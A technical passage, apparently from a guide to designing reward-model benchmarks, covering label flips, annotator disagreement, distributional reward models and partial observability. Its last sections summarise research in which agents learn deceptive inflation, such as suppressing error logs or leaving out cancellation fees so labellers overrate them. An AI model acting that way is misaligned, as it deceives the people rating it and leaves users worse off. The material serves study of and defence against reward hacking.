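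Some training methods try to detect such groups. *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped and reverses the training update for pairs where the estimate exceeds one half. The estimate has to use information other than the group's own labels, such as a pattern that holds in the rest of the data.

Luo and colleagues' method gives each label a weight between 0 (reversed) and 1 (fully trusted). A model that trusts every label fits the data exactly as well as its mirror image, which ranks everything the other way and treats every label as reversed. They start from an ordinary fit to the labels, which steers the method towards trusting them. Trusting the labels is sensible for a whole dataset, but it can fail in a group where most of them are wrong.

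The builder should therefore calculate the flip rate in each of the 16 groups as well as overall. In a condition meant to represent noise, the rate should stay below one half in every group, and preferably well below, since a rate of 45% leaves only a tenth of the original signal.

### Contradictions and repeated labels

All the conditions so far give each pair one label, which may be wrong but can't conflict with another label. Labels can conflict only when a pair is labeled more than once or when the same responses are compared in several pairs.

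If two labels of the same pair are each flipped independently with probability e, they disagree when exactly one is flipped, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), or 32% at e = 0.2. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted their own earlier choices at the same rate, in 24 of 75 comparisons. This doesn't show that they made mistakes 20% of the time, because someone who finds two answers equally good would contradict themselves half of the time without making any mistakes.

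Contradictions between different pairs can take the form of a cycle. Suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C, and that a labeller compares all three pairs. The labels can form a cycle in two ways:

- Only the comparison of A with C is reversed. The labels say that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This has probability (1 − e)²e.
- The other two comparisons are reversed, and A still beats C. The labels say that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. This has probability e²(1 − e).

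The three labels form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), or 16% at e = 0.2. Checking for cycles catches only some of the errors, because in another 33% of cases the labels form a consistent but wrong order. All three labels are right in the remaining 51%.

A reward model gives each response a single number, so it cannot reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The reward of A would have to be higher than itself. The loss on a cycle is lowest when all three responses get the same reward, which leaves a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on each label. Training on a cycle therefore pulls the three rewards together, even if the responses differ a lot in quality.

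Cycles can also arise without mistakes. Three people with different tastes can each rank the responses consistently while their majority votes form a cycle. Repeated labels help to distinguish these cycles from ones caused by random flips. If random flips are the cause, two labels of the same pair should disagree about twice as often as three responses form a cycle. If cycles are common but repeated labels nearly always agree, the cause is something more stable than random flips.

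The training pool in the running example cannot contain a cycle because each response appears in only one pair. To test inconsistency, the builder needs another set, such as 1,000 new prompts with three responses each. At a flip rate of 20%, the 3,000 labels should contain about 160 cycles.

Collecting several labels per pair and keeping the majority removes many random errors, but how many depends heavily on the flip rate for that pair:

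| Flip rate for the pair | Wrong with 1 label | Wrong with 3 | Wrong with 5 | Wrong with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

Taking the majority of five labels per pair, 20,000 labels in total, would reduce the 800 errors in the uniform condition to about 230. In the close-pair condition, the same number of labels would still leave about 635 errors. Where the flip rate is above one half, extra labels make the majority more likely to be wrong.

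These figures assume that the errors are independent, so a simulated slip needs a new random draw for each repeated label.

Comparing a response with many others can also average out errors, even if nobody labels a pair twice. In a theoretical analysis, Aouad and colleagues label every pair in a set of responses once, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and score each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. They prove that, as the set grows, the response with the highest share gets arbitrarily close in quality to the best one. Individual cycles do little harm here because each response's score depends on all its comparisons.

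Reward model training often passes over the data several times, and the injected errors have to stay the same on every pass. If the program redraws the flips each time, most pairs have the correct label on most passes, and the model in effect gets several labels for each pair. Aouad and colleagues drew their labels once and kept them fixed. They also used the same starting model, order of comparisons and evaluation responses with and without the errors.

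### What a noise rate counts

Replacing a share q of binary labels with random ones flips only q/2 of all labels on average, so a noise rate that counts replacements is twice the flip rate.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* trains a Llama-3.1-8B reward model on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate the difference between two responses on seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). It measures random noise by the share of ratings replaced with a draw from all seven levels, each equally likely. When the original rating expressed a preference, three of the seven levels reverse it, one turns it into a tie and three keep its direction. The second and third columns of the table follow from these proportions, and the last two give the paper's average scores.

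| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | Preferences turned into ties | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32.1% | 10.7% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

If a tie counts as half a reversal, the row for 50% of ratings replaced corresponds to a flip rate of 25%. The model's tolerance of arbitrary labels is therefore less remarkable than the 50% figure suggests. When all ratings are replaced, reversed and preserved preferences are equally common, and the scores fall to about chance, as the flip formula predicts.

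According to the paper's main text, performance with 25% of the ratings replaced matches the clean baseline. This is true of RM-Bench, but the RewardBench average fell by 3.9 points. It is hard to tell whether the fall is real, because the researchers report a single score for each condition and other scores move about as much for no obvious reason. For example, in a second experiment they moved ratings up or down by one level. The RewardBench average was 0.808 when they moved 75% of the ratings and 0.846 when they moved all of them, so more noise seemed to raise the average by 3.8 points.

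Moving a rating by one level never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" can become a tie or "better", but not "worse". In this benchmark's terms, the experiment therefore had a flip rate of zero even at 100% corruption, where the paper describes performance as essentially unchanged. The formula picks the direction of each shift at random, so the shifts tend to cancel out, although the paper presents them as the work of annotators who consistently overstate or understate their preferences.

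The scores on RewardBench's reasoning questions are a reason to be cautious about test sets. The model trained on entirely random ratings got 66.8% of them right, while the model that kept half of its original ratings got 61.9%. Chance variation may explain part of this, but a model that has learned nothing about quality should not score far above 50%. Some surface feature of those pairs, such as length or format, may indicate the right answer.

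*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests noisy labels only on its own training method, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would have lost more. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained an ordinary model and their own on 40,000 pairs at noise rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and report that theirs did up to 16.7% better at the highest rate. A rate of 0.4 means 16,000 wrong labels if it is the share of labels reversed, but about 8,000 if it is the share replaced at random.

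## Adding ambiguous pairs and disagreement between people

Suppose 100 people compare two answers about phone plans and 50 choose each one. The pair might be a close call, where both answers recommend the same plan in different words and nobody has a strong preference. Or it might be a split, where one answer recommends a discounted two-year contract and the other recommends a plan without a contract, and half of the people want the discount while half refuse to sign a contract. The soft label is 0.5 in both cases, and a Bradley-Terry model matches it by giving both pairs a margin of zero.

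The benchmark needs different correct answers for close calls and splits. In a close call, neither ranking does harm, so the builder leaves the pair out of pairwise accuracy and checks only that the margin is small. In a split, if half of the people gain 3 units of utility from getting A instead of B and the other half lose 3, either ranking gives half of them an answer they strongly dislike. The correct answer is therefore two rankings, one for each group. A model that can output only one ranking should at least give some sign that people disagree.

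Ambiguous pairs and pairs that people disagree about can have the same vote shares. Asking the same people again separates the two, because only people with firm tastes answer consistently. Another way is to ask how much better the preferred response is. Ambiguous pairs then produce ties and slight preferences, while disagreement produces strong preferences in both directions.

### What labellers disagree about

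Zhang and colleagues looked for divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, meaning pairs with votes on both sides and at least one significant preference. These are the 39% and 24% mentioned earlier. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four labellers judged each one and could call it a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated both responses in each pair from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a builder who wants them needs the separate file of individual votes.

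The researchers examined 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators disagreed and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more such pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | How the responses differ | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | They answer different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
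| Verbosity | One gives more detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | They use lists, headings or paragraphs differently | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | They differ in style, as two poems might | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | They assume different levels of expertise | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | One objects on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One calls the task impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
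| Two refusals | They refuse in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | At least one contains a mistake or invented fact | 14% | 24% |

The three classifiers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The percentages are rough as a result, but verbosity comes first in both datasets by a clear margin. Balancing length, as the running example does, doesn't remove disagreement about verbosity, because some people would still want the long answer and others the short one. Given the zeros in the last column, a benchmark built from HelpSteer2's contested pairs would contain hardly any disputes about refusals.

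### How decisive reward models are on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority label for each pair and another on every individual vote, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. They then averaged, over held-out pairs, the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. A pair is "strongly divided" if each response had at least one labeller who significantly preferred it.

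| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Strongly divided | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models' probabilities were about as far from 0.5 on divided pairs as on agreed ones. Training on all the votes lowered all the probabilities but left those for divided and agreed pairs about the same. Agreed pairs should have received clearly higher probabilities, even if 0.80 is defensible for a divided pair because a three-to-one vote counts as divided and should get 0.75. The models did give lower probabilities to ties, so they learned something about close calls, though almost nothing about split votes.

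The researchers then tested whether a model's output could identify the strongly divided pairs. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Suppose the detector treats smaller margins as more suspicious, two divided pairs have margins of 0.2 and 1.5, and two agreed pairs have margins of 0.9 and 2.0. Of the four possible comparisons, the detector gets only 1.5 against 0.9 wrong, so the AUROC is 0.75.

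For ordinary reward models, the researchers used small margins in this way. They also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response. One type predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. If two sampled rewards differ by less than 0.5 in either direction, the result counts as a tie. A difference from 0.5 to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training fits the predicted proportions of these outcomes to the labellers' votes. The detector flags pairs with a low value of |μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB), and the researchers chose λ using 500 other pairs. They compared this with an earlier version, proposed by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that learns only from which response won. Another type of model predicts how many people would give a response each rating from 1 to 5.

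| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 0.651 | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70B | 0.638 | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, winners only | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, graded votes | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
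| Distribution over ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

Predicting a spread did not reduce accuracy when the training used graded votes, and it made detecting disagreement better than guessing, though even the best AUROC, 0.648, is weak. Nemotron, a reward model from Nvidia, scored only 0.400 when small margins were flagged as disagreement. Flagging large margins instead would have scored 0.600, nearly as much as the graded-vote model's 0.615, possibly because people split over conspicuous differences, such as length and format, which also produce large margins. A benchmark should therefore include a single-score baseline whose direction the builder chooses on separate pairs, just as the researchers chose λ. MultiPref's test set has only 74 strongly divided pairs and 127 agreed ones, so a useless detector could score anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.58 by chance.

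### Three ways to build a pair without one winner

The simplest way to make an ambiguous pair is to narrow the quality gap between its two texts. In the running example, a lead of one point gives a preference probability of 0.55, and two texts written from the same list of attributes give exactly 0.50. The builder can add 60 pairs of the second kind to supplement the test core. The two texts should have the same length and format and recommend the same kind of product, because a difference in any of these could turn a close call into a split between people.

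Another way to make a pair ambiguous is to leave out of the prompt the fact that would settle the comparison. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues built a large dataset this way in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024). In one of their examples, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response stresses nutrition and history, and the other stresses the economics of the food industry. Which is better depends on whether the essay is for a nutrition class or a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the material, and every context has a counterpart that reverses the preference. The dataset has 10,167 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, and the two sets share no prompts. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time when the context was a one-sentence criterion and 95% when it was a longer scenario.

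Without the context, the nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested were right 49% to 52% of the time. With the one-sentence criterion, the eight models they had not trained on such pairs scored 68% to 93%, and the one they had trained scored 98.5%. A builder wants low scores without the context because they suggest that the right choice depends on it. On Preference Bench, an existing dataset that also supplies contexts, the same models scored 80% to 95% without reading them, so the contexts there are rarely needed to make the right choice.

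Models can also fail to use context they are given. The researchers added an instruction that the response should be nonsense and the rating random, which should have lowered agreement with the original human votes to 50%. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, still agreed with 72% of the votes from Chatbot Arena. The builder should therefore test each prompt with each of its two contexts and with neither. A model has responded to the ambiguity if it gives 0.5 without context and the right ranking with it, but one that gives 0.5 every time may be unable to tell the responses apart.

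Pitis and colleagues also derived a bound that helps interpret the three results. Let Δ be the true difference in utility between two responses, averaged over contexts. Let Δz be that difference in context z, and let p(z) be how common the context is. Hats mark the model's estimates.

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δz − Δ̂z| + Σ |Δ̂z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|

The first sum is the error in judging the pair once the context is known, and the prompts that include a context measure it directly. The second is the error in estimating how common each context is, which matters more when the context makes a large difference. If a model does well with the context and badly without it, the second sum is the likely cause.

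The last recipe, which the running example uses for its two-group condition, mixes labels from groups with different utilities. The groups need to disagree about something visible in the pairs. If the builder reversed 40% of the labels on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs, a reward model could not distinguish these pairs from the rest, and the condition would amount to uniform flips. If the builder instead chose the 2,000 closest pairs, the labels would match those of the close-pair condition.

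Every pair in the example therefore compares a response that recommends an option with a fixed contract and one that recommends an option without. The 15-point scale ignores contracts, and the response that scores higher on it recommends the contract in half of the pairs at each level of closeness and for each combination of length and format. The majority, 60% of labellers, judges by the scale alone. The minority deducts 16 points for a contract, which is more than the largest lead, so it always picks the response without one. The two groups agree on 2,000 training pairs and disagree on the other 2,000. Since the minority supplies 40% of the labels on every kind of pair, 800 labels, or 20% of the pool, differ from the majority's preference.

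Across the whole pool, the response without a contract wins 2,800 of the 4,000 labels. As in the previous section's example of labellers who favour longer answers, the labels look the same whether they come from a sincere taste or a shared mistake. Only the builder knows which, and the builder records it in the answer key.

The test core has 120 contested pairs and 120 agreed ones, and results for the two halves belong in separate columns. When the lead is only one point, the contract may be easier for a reward model to learn than the small difference in quality. The model would then get the agreed pairs right and the contested ones wrong. Its average accuracy would be 50%, the same as expected from guessing, even though it had learned the minority's taste very well.

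### Turning several tastes into one ranking

A reward model with one score per response has to combine the groups' preferences, and the method of combining them can change which response wins. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of utility from getting A instead of B, and 40% lose 3. The average change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so B has the higher average utility. But if everyone votes without error for the response that gives them more utility, A wins by 60 to 40.

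If people instead vote according to the Bradley-Terry model, the share of votes for A is

0.6 × σ(1) + 0.4 × σ(−3) = 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.458

and B wins. People with a mild preference for A vote for B about a quarter of the time, while people with a strong preference for B almost never vote for A. Random voting therefore reveals something about the strength of preferences, but not everything. If the first group grows to 70%, the average still favours B, at −0.2, while A now gets 53% of the Bradley-Terry votes.

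Siththaranjan and colleagues study the general problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but greatly harms the minority.

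Their main theorem identifies the voting rule that ordinary training applies in such cases. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats the other responses:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over all n responses b

With unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks one response above another exactly when it has the higher Borda count, which here is equivalent to a higher average vote share against the other responses. With only two responses, the majority's choice has the higher Borda count, but adding a third can change that. Suppose that 60% of people rank A above B above C, 40% rank B above C above A, and nobody makes mistakes. A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, an average of 60%. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. The fitted model gives B a 58% probability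 of beating A, although 60% of people prefer A. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other responses the builder includes.

The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A ranks first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons recover the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. In general, though, no method can recover that order from comparisons alone, because different orders can produce the same votes. In the example above, if the 60% gained 3 and the 40% lost 1, the average would favour A by 1.4, but the error-free votes would still be 60 to 40.

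They also ran a small simulation in which the alternatives are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility equals the number itself. From 0.8 up, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so the average utility still equals the number. The learned utilities closely followed the Borda count, which gives the alternatives at 0.4 and 0.9 the same score of 0.5, even though the second has more than twice the average utility of the first.

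The same conflict arises on the contested pairs in the running example. The table compares the response that recommends the contract, which is the better one here on the 15-point scale, with the other response.

| Lead in points | Majority's utility difference | Minority's utility difference | Average | Error-free votes | Bradley-Terry votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | −3.0 | −1.08 | 60% | 35% |
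| 3 | +0.6 | −2.6 | −0.68 | 60% | 42% |
| 7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | +0.12 | 60% | 54% |
| 15 | +3.0 | −0.2 | +1.72 | 60% | 75% |

Switching the rule from majority vote to average utility reverses the correct answer on 60 of the 240 test pairs, so a reward model could lose 25 points of accuracy without any change in its scores. The designer therefore has to state the rule before testing. In the running example, labellers vote without error within their groups, so the training labels don't show how strongly each group feels. A key based on average utility would penalise models for lacking that information, so the main key for pairwise accuracy follows the majority.

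### Majority labels, soft labels and labels by group

The simplest answer key uses the majority vote, but it treats a 60 to 40 split like a unanimous vote. A model that sides with the minority on a contested pair loses as many points as one that prefers invented facts. Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge with a standard prompt named a winner on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided labellers and 73.1% of those they agreed on. When labellers were divided over a pair in which one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. The researchers therefore recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. They used their rating model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a test built from real user requests, by how divisive the answers were predicted to be. Of the top 50,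 21 raised the question of whether to comply or refuse, and 8 were underspecified.

A soft key records the 60:40 vote, but real soft labels are coarse. Four voters can only produce shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and on a 60:40 pair they are unanimous 16% of the time. The running example avoids this because the builder knows the exact shares.

Whether soft labels also make better training data depends on the test. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on soft labels from MultiPref scored 71.7% on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear answer, while the same model trained on majority labels scored 75.9%. On the human votes in PPE, the soft-label model did better, scoring 59.3% against 57.1%. Its probabilities were also closer to those votes, with an average squared error of 0.236 against 0.295.

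Soft keys still assign 0.5 to both a close call and an even split. A key with labels by group separates them, because the groups' rankings agree in a close call and conflict in an even split. In the running example, a reward model that always follows the majority agrees with the minority on 120 of the 240 test pairs. A model that always avoids contracts agrees with the minority on all 240 and with the majority on 120. Neither can agree with more than 80% of individual judgements, and that ceiling applies to any model that scores each response the same for everyone.

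Two earlier proposals start from this limit. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate objective and looks for solutions that cannot serve one group better without serving another worse. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) infers a hidden description of each user and makes the reward depend on it. Results from Pitis and colleagues suggest that such an inference might need only a few choices. Their reward model predicted an average of 53% of five invented users' choices when it had no information about them. Accuracy rose to 64% when GPT-4 Turbo first wrote a profile from two of the user's choices, to 76% with 32 choices, and to 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo also made the users' choices, so real people would probably be harder to summarise.

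Labels by group are less realistic, because most preference datasets don't record who belongs to which group. This isn't a problem for a benchmark with simulated groups, where the builder can report all three keys from the same 240 pairs, with the majority key first.

### Models that predict a spread of rewards

A distributional reward model could in principle predict two narrow distributions for a close call and two wide ones for a pair that people disagree about. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured the share of variation in reward that came from differences between responses rather than from the predicted spread. It was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. The combined model was trained without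 information about which instruction each labeller had followed, so the drop reflects a conflict that the researchers knew was there. A benchmark can run the same check by training a separate model on each group's labels and another on the mixture.

The spread helped only when the researchers used it to rank responses. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, an ordinary model trained on the combined labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Two distributional models preferred it 30.5% and 32.1% of the time when the researchers ranked responses by average reward. Ranking by the lowest 1% of the predicted distribution instead lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs stayed within about two points of the ordinary model's.

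*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out a weakness in learning the spread from comparisons. If rewards follow normal distributions, the probability of preferring A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For a single pair the problem is worse, since a 50:50 vote forces the two means to be equal but is compatible with any spread at all. That is exactly the difference between a close call and a split. In training, the predicted means and spreads stayed strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not learned them as separate quantities.

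The proposed remedy adds two yes-or-no labels per response, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The shares of judgements above the two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation. For example, with thresholds at −1 and 1, shares of 84% and 16% give a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while shares of 69% and 31% give the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

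In experiments on MultiPref, anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% for the ordinary soft-label model to 80.4%, but accuracy on PPE's human votes fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The RewardBench gain is probably because the anchors carried information about quality from a stronger model, which none of the baselines received. Each anchor also came from a single automatic score per response, not from a range of people, so it probably can't show how much people disagree. A fair test would give the same anchors to an ordinary reward model.

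A normal distribution has only one peak, so it represents two opposed camps as one wide group in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models*, from September 2026, removes this restriction. Its reward model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a reward, conditioned on the prompt and response. Repeating this many times gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have any shape. The paper compares these samples with repeated human annotations and reports that the rewards formed more distinct peaks as annotators disagreed more.

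Several peaks need not mean that people disagree, however. The version of the model that learns from preference pairs uses artificial targets of +0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. A response in a close call wins about half of the time, so training on many similar cases would pull its reward towards both targets and could produce two peaks even though nobody feels strongly. The running example can test for this by computing the AUROC twice, once for the 120 contested pairs against the 120 agreed ones, as Zhang and colleagues did with real votes, and once for the contested pairs against the 60 supplementary close calls. A model that passes only the first test may have learned that a label is hard to predict without learning that people disagree.

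## Adding labels from people who see only part of the facts

Suppose two answers recommend different phone plans. Each answer looks worth 5 points of utility, but each plan has a cancellation fee that reduces that by 3, so both answers are worth 2 points. Only one answer mentions its fee. A labeller who knew about both fees would pick either answer with equal probability.

A labeller who can't look up the plans has to guess whether the silent answer leaves out a fee. If they put the chance at 20%, they value the silent answer at 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 4.4 points and the open one at 2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer the silent answer with probability σ(4.4 − 2) = 0.92. The preference disappears only if they are certain that the silent answer leaves out a fee.

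Asking more people who have the same information reinforces the error. The majority of three such labellers picks the silent answer 98% of the time, and the majority of five picks it 99.5% of the time. The true margin is zero, but a margin estimated from 25 labels would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.0 to 3.8, and 400 labels would narrow it to about 2.0 to 2.8.

If one in five answers that don't mention a fee really does conceal one, the labellers are right to value such answers at 4.4 on average. But a chatbot trained on these labels learns to leave fees out, so the share rises above one in five and their estimate of 4.4 becomes too high.

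### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general case. An AI agent produces a history s, meaning everything that happened, and the labeller sees only an observation o, such as a log file. The labeller has a belief B(s | o) about which history lies behind the observation, and values the observation at the average over that belief:

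V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β[V(o) − V(o′)])

Here G(s) is the true value of a history and β is the rationality constant, as in B-Pref. Standard reward model training assumes that the labeller saw everything, so it treats V as if it were G. The difference is an overestimate when V is higher than G and an underestimate when V is lower.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent's behaviour with a reference, usually the behaviour with the highest true value. In deceptive inflation, the agent increases the labeller's average overestimate and looks better to the labeller. In overjustification, it reduces the labeller's average underestimate but has a lower true value. They prove that if each history always produces the same observation, an agent that is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true reward must show at least one of these failures,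 relative to a truly optimal agent that scores lower under the learned reward.

Leaving out the fee is deceptive inflation, because it makes the labeller overestimate the answer by 2.4 points. The same labeller can also cause overjustification. Suppose neither plan has a fee. A short answer is worth 5 points, and the same answer with a long proof that there is no fee is worth 4.5, because the proof wastes the reader's time. The labeller values the long answer at 4.5 and the short one at 4.4, so prefers the long one with probability 0.52. Someone who knew the facts would prefer the short one with probability 0.62.

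The distortion disappears on average when the labeller knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, a case the researchers call unrealistic.

### What labels can't settle

The researchers tested the theory on two small installation tasks in which the labeller sees only the log. In the first, the agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software toolkit, for another 10. It loses 5 points if an installation visibly fails. It can also suppress error messages, but it loses 6 points if it hides a failure this way.

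With a 50% chance of success, attempting CUDA earns an average of 3.5 points in total with normal logging and 3.0 with errors suppressed. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the labeller thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried. Suppressing errors therefore appears to the labeller to average 4.5 points. By the paper's formula, normal logging would look better only if the labeller put the probability of a hidden failure above 83%.

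In the second task, the agent installs Python and can then add the NumPy package. A successful quiet installation leaves no message. The labeller can confirm success from a long log, but finds it annoying. The table compares standard training with training that accounts for the labeller's belief.

| Task and chance of success | Belief on seeing a silent log | Best action | Standard training | Belief-aware training |
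|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that the agent hid a failure | Install with normal log | Install, suppressing errors | Install, suppressing errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that the agent hid a failure | Stop after the drivers | Install with normal log | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy installed quietly | Install quietly | Stop after Python | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy installed quietly | Install quietly | Install with long log | Install quietly |

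Standard training led to the wrong action every time. The first row is deceptive inflation, the second and fourth are overjustification, and the third meets both definitions. Each reward model learned from 28 pairs of histories and the labeller's exact choice probabilities, so there was no sampling error. Within each condition, all ten training runs ended in the same action. When the researchers varied the labeller's belief and the penalty, the agent's behaviour changed where the formulas predicted in the CUDA task, and in all but four settings of the NumPy task. These experiments confirm the mathematics in a tiny environment, but they can't show how large the effect is in a reward model that reads text.

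Knowing the labeller's belief didn't help in the first row. A successful CUDA installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labels depend only on the average value of the two cases, weighted by the labeller's belief. If the labeller thinks the cases are equally likely, valuing both at 10 produces the same labels as valuing the one without suppression at 0 and the one with it at 20. A reward model that learns the second pair of values fits the labels just as well, but it rewards suppressing errors.

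In general, another value function G̃ produces the same choice probabilities as G exactly when

G̃ = G + D + c

where c is a constant and D is any difference that averages to zero, under the labeller's belief, for every possible observation. D must also be a sum of rewards for individual steps. Even unlimited labels can't remove D. In the NumPy task, D has to be zero, because the other logs fix the rewards that the silent log leaves open. In the second row the labels do leave a nonzero D possible, and the researchers attribute the correct result to luck.

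In practice, a developer knows the labellers' beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the learned values, provided that D has to be zero. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes using a model flexible enough to cover the labeller's true belief without identifying it exactly, but this too is theoretical. A benchmark can avoid much of the difficulty by hiding one fact at a time, so that a single probability describes the belief.

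### How much missing information changes people's judgements

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with the help of a chatbot. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features that the store page hid. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something learned whether it met their requirement. Participants then rated the service again. Half of them used a chatbot trained on feedback given before the outcome, and half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied the training feedback for both chatbots.

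| Chatbot's training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Utility is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one. Participants' first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, although one chatbot left its users much worse off. After participants learned the outcome, their rating of the first chatbot fell by 1.09 points, while their rating of the second barely changed. The same missing fact can therefore distort ratings a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the chatbot takes advantage of users not knowing it. The experiment is an imperfect guide to preference labels because participants rated one conversation instead of comparing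 two, and those who bought nothing learned nothing new before the second rating.

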